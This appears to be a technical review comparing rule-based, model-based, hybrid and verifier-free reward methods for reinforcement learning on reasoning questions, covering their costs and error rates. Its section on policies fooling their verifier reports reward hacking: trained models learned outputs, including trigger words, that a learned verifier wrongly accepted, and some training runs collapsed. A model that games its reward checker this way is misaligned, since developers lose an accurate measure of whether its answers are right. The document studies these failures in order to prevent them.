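Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much the answer options help by removing them from SuperGPQA questions in mathematics and engineering whose answers are mathematical objects. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1 to 57.2 percent, and that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of the models in these experiments, fell from 69.3 to 53.7 percent. (The text of their paper gives smaller drops because it compares the multiple-choice scores with averages over all of PrincipiaBench, which includes other questions.) Some decline is inevitable because the model can no longer guess from the options.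 But two models with equal multiple-choice scores could differ considerably in how well they derive an answer without options.

A multiple-choice score also doesn't measure wording. A policy trained with a rule-based verifier might leave out units, shorten an explanation until it is ambiguous, or give a bare number where a reader needs a sentence, and its score wouldn't change as long as it picked the right letter.

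Averages over subjects can also hide uneven effects. With a model-based verifier, General-Reasoner's 7B model gained 17.0 points over its starting model in MMLU-Pro chemistry but only 6.6 in law. Ma and colleagues did not break down the rule-based run by subject, so their overall gap of 2.0 points could combine a negligible loss in subjects based on calculation with a larger loss in more verbal ones.

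Results vary widely across the few comparisons on tests that aren't multiple-choice. Better verification gained about 10 points on HardVerify-Math for Qwen2.5-7B. It gained 3.3 points on PrincipiaBench after training on DeepScaleR and 14.8 after training on the Principia Collection. The gap between rules and RLPR on Yu and colleagues' held-out general questions, which mix several answer types, was 0.2 points for Qwen, 8.3 for Llama and −0.3 for Gemma. HardVerify-Math and PrincipiaBench consist of math and physics problems, and Yu and colleagues do not report their held-out results by answer type. The loss on free-form questions in law or history, where rules reject correct answers most often, therefore remains unmeasured.

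## What it costs to replace the rules

A developer who finds these losses too large can replace the rules with a language model, use one to recheck answers the rules reject, correct the training update for the rules' errors, or do without a verifier. Each option requires extra computing or preparation. The two that rely on a language model's judgments also risk rewarding wrong answers, which rules seldom do.

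### A language model as verifier

A large model such as Gemini 2.0 could judge the answers, but Ma and colleagues considered this too expensive for a full training run. Instead, they fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on solutions and verdicts that Gemini 2.0 Flash had already produced while they were filtering their questions.

The resulting verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the short answer extracted from the policy's response, but not the policy's reasoning. It writes out its own reasoning and ends with "true" or "false". Because it receives the question, it can accept 45° for π/4 only when the question allows it.

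This design replaces only the comparison. A program still has to extract the final answer, and if it can't, the response gets a reward of −0.5, even when it contains the answer in an unexpected form.

Unlike a set of rules, the verifier takes up GPU memory and generates text for every rollout. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, cite its memory use as one reason to avoid such models. Huang and colleagues reduced the memory burden by moving the verifier off the GPUs whenever it was idle, while other teams give the verifier its own GPUs or a separate server. Ma and colleagues trained policies with 4 or 7 billion parameters in about two days on 32 H100 GPUs, and policies with 14 billion in about four days, but they do not report how much of that time was spent on verification.

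A small model can reject more correct answers than rules do. Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model not trained specifically as a verifier, on their four mathematics datasets. On its own it accepted only 72 to 78 percent of correct answers, while Math-Verify accepted 88 to 95 percent. They suggest that small models overthink simple cases. Ma and colleagues' verifier, which is the same size, accepted 96 to 98 percent.

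### Rechecking only the rejections

When rules accept an answer, they are nearly always right, so almost all of their mistakes are among the rejections. A hybrid verifier therefore keeps every acceptance and sends only the rejected answers to a language model. If the rules have recall $R$ and the model recovers a share $m$ of the correct answers they reject, the combined recall is

$$R_{\text{hybrid}} = R + (1 - R)\,m$$

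On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify's recall was 0.935, and the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered half of the correct answers that Math-Verify missed. The formula gives a combined recall of 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.5 ≈ 0.968, which is what Huang and colleagues measured. The model was worse than the rules on its own, but adding it still raised recall because it could not reject the easy answers that the rules had already accepted.

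The model also rechecks every wrong answer that the rules correctly rejected. Of the rejected DeepScaleR answers that it accepted, 30 percent were wrong. The hybrid's precision was still 0.986, because the rules had accepted far more answers than the model added. On general questions, the rules' share would not be so dominant. If 300 of 1,000 rollouts are correct, rules with a recall of 0.47 accept 141. If the model recovered half of the remaining 159, and 30 percent of the answers it accepted were again wrong, it would add about 80 correct answers and 34 wrong ones, and precision would fall to about 87 percent.

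Huang and colleagues report that rechecking with this model added 25.7 percent to training time, or more than 18 hours on a three-day run, which is about the length of theirs. Xu and colleagues report an overhead of only 6 percent for TinyV, which also has 1.5 billion parameters. One likely reason for the difference is that TinyV outputs only "True" or "False", while the model Huang and colleagues used writes out its reasoning first. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of TinyV that reasons before answering, but left it out of their main experiments because the longer outputs caused significant delays.

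The 6 percent excludes the work of building TinyV. Xu and colleagues collected 638,000 labelled examples, some from real rejections and some from answer variants written by a 72-billion-parameter model. They trained TinyV on a balanced sample of 159,000.

Both overhead figures come from mathematics, and rechecking would probably add more overhead on general questions because the rules reject more answers there. If the policy is right half the time, rules with a recall of 0.93 leave 54 percent of rollouts to recheck, and rules with a recall of 0.47 leave 77 percent. If the policy is right only 30 percent of the time, the rules with the lower recall leave 86 percent, and the hybrid saves little compared with checking every answer with the model.

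Huang and colleagues found that longer training did not close the gap between their rule-based and hybrid runs, so a developer may not be able to match a hybrid verifier by spending the same computing power on more training with the rules. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result from training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with artificial verifier errors and varying the number of rollouts per question. The accuracy gap persisted even with substantially more computation, contrary to the prediction that errors affect only the speed of learning.

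### Correcting the update for a known error rate

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the faulty verdicts and changes how training uses them. It assumes that errors are random, with a false-positive rate $F$ and a false-negative rate $N$.

Their backward correction recovers the true reward on average. Subtracting $F$ from the observed reward $r$ and dividing by $J$, which is $1 - F - N$, gives

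$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - F}{1 - F - N}$$

The average of $\hat{r}$ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect verifier.

Their forward correction needs only $N$. It changes the weight of each rollout in the update so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with true rewards. One pair of weights that does this is $N$ for an accepted answer and $-(1 - N)$ for a rejected one. The average weights are then

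$$\text{correct: } (1-N)N - N(1-N) = 0$$

$$\text{wrong: } FN - (1-F)(1-N) = -(1 - F - N)$$

On average, each update lowers the probability of wrong answers and has no direct effect on correct ones. Since the probabilities of all answers must sum to 1, the lost probability shifts to the correct answers. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the update.

The table applies both corrections to a verifier with a recall of 0.47 and no false positives.

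| | Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Average, correct | Average, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Backward correction | 2.13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |

The backward correction becomes erratic when the verifier is poor. If recall were 0.1, each accepted answer would count ten times, and a few lucky acceptances would dominate the update. GRPO's group comparison would undo any shift or rescaling of the rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, both methods therefore apply the correction after GRPO computes its advantages.

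The table also suggests that there may be little to correct. Correct answers score higher than wrong ones in every row, including the raw rewards, so a larger learning rate could make up for the smaller update. The corrections should help mainly through factors this simple setting omits, such as the drift penalty or a false-negative rate that changes during training.

To estimate $N$ during a run, Cai and colleagues send about 10 percent of the rules' rejections to a small language model. Suppose a batch has 8,192 rollouts, of which 30 percent are correct, and the rules' recall is 0.47. The rules reject about 7,000, so the model checks about 700. If it marks 18.5 percent of those correct, the developer can infer that the rules reject about 53 percent of correct answers, with a standard error of about two percentage points. This takes a tenth of the rechecking that a full hybrid needs, but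 the correction uses only the overall rate. Most of the correct answers the rules rejected remain unidentified, and the update still counts them as wrong.

In an experiment where Cai and colleagues made false negatives depend on the answer's format, the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2, according to Gupta and Joshi. With real verifiers, the gain over an ordinary rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate how often the reward is wrong and then remove the resulting bias, but someone has to prepare a set of labelled examples for their estimates.

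The assumption that all correct answers face the same risk of rejection is doubtful for general questions. Suppose half of the correct answers are numbers and half are text, and the rules reject 15 percent of the numbers and 91 percent of the text. The overall rejection rate is 53 percent, so the backward correction multiplies every accepted reward by 2.13. Correct numerical answers then earn 1.81 on average and correct text answers 0.19. The reward across all correct answers averages 1, as it should, but numbers still earn more than nine times as much as text, the same ratio as before the correction.

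A developer could estimate a separate rate for each type of answer, which would help with numeric answers. But for text, the multiplier would be about 11, so the update would depend on very few acceptances. If the rules accept no answer to a question, the backward correction has no reward to enlarge, and the forward correction can't identify the correct answers either. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which wrong reference answers followed the model's own typical mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

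### Rewards without a verifier

Yu and colleagues designed RLPR to train without a verdict on whether each answer is correct. They replace the final answer in a rollout with the reference answer, then run the text through the policy once to find the probability it assigns to each token of the reference. The reward is the mean of these probabilities. Sound reasoning should make the reference answer more likely and so raise the reward, even if the policy would have worded the answer differently.

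VeriFree, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, uses the probability of the whole reference answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. It follows from the ordinary 0-or-1 reward if only one string counts as correct. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning, $y^*$ the reference answer and $\pi$ the policy. After writing $z$, the policy writes exactly $y^*$ with probability $\pi(y^* \mid x, z)$ and would then earn 1, so its average reward is

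$$1 \times \pi(y^* \mid x, z) + 0 \times \big(1 - \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big) = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

VeriFree uses the average reward that an exact-match verifier would give across the policy's possible answers. The verifier itself rewards the policy only when it happens to write the reference answer, so VeriFree's updates vary less by chance.

The example below shows how the two rewards score a paraphrase of the reference "secondary school teachers". Each word counts as one token, and the probabilities are invented.

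| Answer the reasoning leads to | "secondary" | "school" | "teachers" | RLPR (mean) | VeriFree (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| secondary school teachers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| secondary school (correct) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| primary school teachers (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

VeriFree gives the correct paraphrase almost no reward. RLPR gives it more, but gives nearly the same reward to the wrong answer, because two of the three words match the reference. Under both methods, the policy gets the most reward by reasoning towards the reference's wording.

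The mean does have the important advantage of being more stable than the product. Yu and colleagues give the example of two responses with token probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The product is five times as large for the second response, while the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. When they replaced the mean in RLPR with a likelihood based on the product, the score on TheoremQA fell from 55.4 to 33.5.

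Long answers make the product even less useful. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.53 for six tokens and 0.04 for thirty. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. This limit and a further quality filter left about 61,000 of the roughly 230,000 questions in Ma and colleagues' collection. The length limit excludes many of the free-form answers for which a developer would want to replace the rules.

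RLPR also corrects for answers that are easy to guess. It computes the same mean with the reasoning left out, subtracts it, and sets negative results to zero, so the reward reflects only what the reasoning adds. Removing this step lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points.

RLPR's reward distinguishes correct from wrong responses better than the invented example might suggest. On the 50 general questions that people graded, Gupta and Joshi put its AUC at about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for Ma and colleagues' verifier. But they warn that rewards of this kind give correct paraphrases too little credit.

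Extra reference answers improved VeriFree only slightly, but this result may understate their value. Zhou and colleagues collected the extra answers by sampling from a model trained on mathematics and keeping those that Math-Verify accepted. The test therefore covered only variants that the rules could already match, not the paraphrases that make answers to general questions hard to verify.

VeriFree partly makes up for this by training the policy to write the reference answer, with more weight when the preceding reasoning already makes that answer likely. If the reasoning leads to 7 apples but the reference answer is 6, training on "6" at full weight would teach the policy to give answers that contradict its reasoning.

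Both methods need little compute. Scoring a reference answer takes a single pass through the policy, which is much faster than generating text, and needs no second model in memory. Zhou and colleagues trained policies with up to 8 billion parameters on eight H100 GPUs. They also trained the same starting models with Ma and colleagues' verifier. On MMLU-Pro, the largest policy scored 67.2 with VeriFree and 65.9 with the verifier, and the smallest scored 46.9 and 47.0.

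Yu and colleagues were less successful with VeriFree. Their reproduction on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.4 over seven tests, below the 52.0 of the General-Reasoner model, which was trained with a verifier. In a separate test on a smaller model, VeriFree's score dropped by 8 points with one wording of the prompt, while RLPR's results stayed stable. Yu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but a reward that comes from the policy's own probabilities may well be more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

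### When a policy learns to fool its verifier

DeepSeek-AI chose rules partly because policies can exploit a learned reward. Huang and colleagues saw this happen with a verifier that had looked like an improvement. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 examples where the model's verdict matched GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on mathematics answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

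They then used it in a hybrid verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct-Verified. After about 200 steps, the verifier's rewards began to exceed those GPT-4o would have given, and the gap reached about 0.2. The policy had learned to produce outputs that the verifier accepted even though they contained no real answer. The rules could not prevent this, because a hybrid verifier passes every answer they reject to the language model.

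| Verifier in training | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 41.4 |
| Hybrid with Ma and colleagues' verifier | 45.0 |
| Hybrid with the exploited verifier | 35.9 |

The final score is one question out of 198 below the untrained model's, so it does not show that training made the policy worse. The growing gap between the two sets of rewards is better evidence of exploitation. The same verifier also failed in mathematics, after about 450 steps on DeepScaleR and 400 on Skywork-OR1, where the policy finished 3.2 points below the one trained with rules.

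A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor predictor of whether a policy will exploit it during training. The version without fine-tuning was less accurate, but the policy did not exploit it. The policy also did not exploit Ma and colleagues' verifier, although that model accepted 28.5 percent of the wrong answers in one adversarial set. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find some of these weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi found that published studies rarely train policies with more than 32 billion parameters, so a stronger policy might well exploit verifiers that have seemed safe so far.

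Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which ten runs differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed after the policy found outputs that its verifier wrongly accepted. Training the verifier further on such outputs made it much more resistant and prevented collapse, but a new search still found others that it accepted between 9 and 31 percent of the time.

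Egashira and colleagues reproduced the problem under controlled conditions with their arithmetic task. As Gupta and Joshi recount, one verifier accepted wrong answers whenever the response contained a particular word, and the policy's true success rate ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a perfect verifier. With a different trigger, the true success rate levelled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because answering correctly still earned more reward. The harm depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the policy produced it before training.

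Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten meant that training was delayed rather than permanently stuck at a plateau. Preventing collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and a developer who had one would have little reason to use the faulty verifier at all.

### Verifiers that give only a verdict

Huang and colleagues got a steadier result from xVerify-3B, a model that Chen and colleagues trained to give a verdict without reasoning. In a hybrid verifier on DeepScaleR, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy's score on the 2024 AIME was still at its peak of 21.7 near the end of the run. xVerify-3B also accepted at most about 1 percent of deceptive answers in the main categories they tested.

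They give two possible reasons. A verifier that reasons first can be misled by its own text, which a deceptive answer can influence, while a verifier that gives only a verdict writes no such text. The verdict-only verifier's training also concentrates on distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore superficial features.

This was a single run on mathematics questions. No comparable run tested a verdict-only model on general questions, where it would have to judge many more kinds of answer. TinyV also gives only a verdict, but Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported.

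The design lowers accuracy, since a model that writes no working may struggle to compare long formulas. A larger xVerify model probably had this problem in the tests by Li and colleagues. A hybrid verifier can partly compensate, because the rules handle most of the algebra and the model mainly has to judge differences in wording.

### When a missed correct answer is the lesser harm

If errors are random, the choice between rules and a replacement depends mostly on $J$, recall minus the false-positive rate, which Rad and colleagues found to determine the direction of learning. When rules accept 93 percent of correct answers, a replacement can raise recall by at most seven percentage points. It therefore lowers $J$ if it accepts more than 7 percent of wrong answers, even if it never misses a correct one. When rules accept only 47 percent of correct answers, a replacement can raise recall by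 up to 53 points, so it can make many more mistakes and still raise $J$.

On the human-graded questions of Yu and colleagues, replacing the rules with Ma and colleagues' verifier would raise $J$ from 0.22 to 0.38 on general questions but lower it from 0.90 to 0.84 in mathematics. Other language models do worse in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones, both higher rates than the rules produced.

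False positives are more dangerous on hard questions. Suppose a policy answers correctly 50 times in 1,000, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. It rewards 45 correct answers and 95 wrong ones. If the 95 wrong answers have nothing in common, the average update still favours correct answers, because a correct answer is nine times as likely to be rewarded. But if they share a feature that the policy can reproduce, training will reinforce it and the false-positive rate will climb. Rules with a recall of 0.47 would reward only about 24 of the correct answers, but none of the wrong ones.

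Missing a correct answer is therefore the lesser harm when the policy can learn to trigger the alternative verifier's mistakes, or when the rules already recognise most correct answers. That is no longer clear when the rules reject nearly every correct answer of some type, because the policy then learns almost nothing from those questions.

For mathematics with short answers, the case for keeping the rules is strong because they are fast, their mistakes can be inspected, and better code can remove many of those mistakes at little risk. Huang and colleagues recommend rules wherever both precision and recall are high. Elsewhere they recommend a hybrid, preferably with a model that gives only a verdict. The case for replacing or supplementing the rules is stronger for general questions, where rules leave many correct answers unrewarded. Gupta and Joshi add that moving from rules to a language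 model replaces a mild error with a dangerous one only if the policy can trigger the model's false positives.

Checking whether it can do so adds another expense. Huang and colleagues had the policy answer 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and asked GPT-4o to grade the responses. Comparing those grades with the verifier's rewards revealed the exploitation on general questions, which the rewards alone had not shown.
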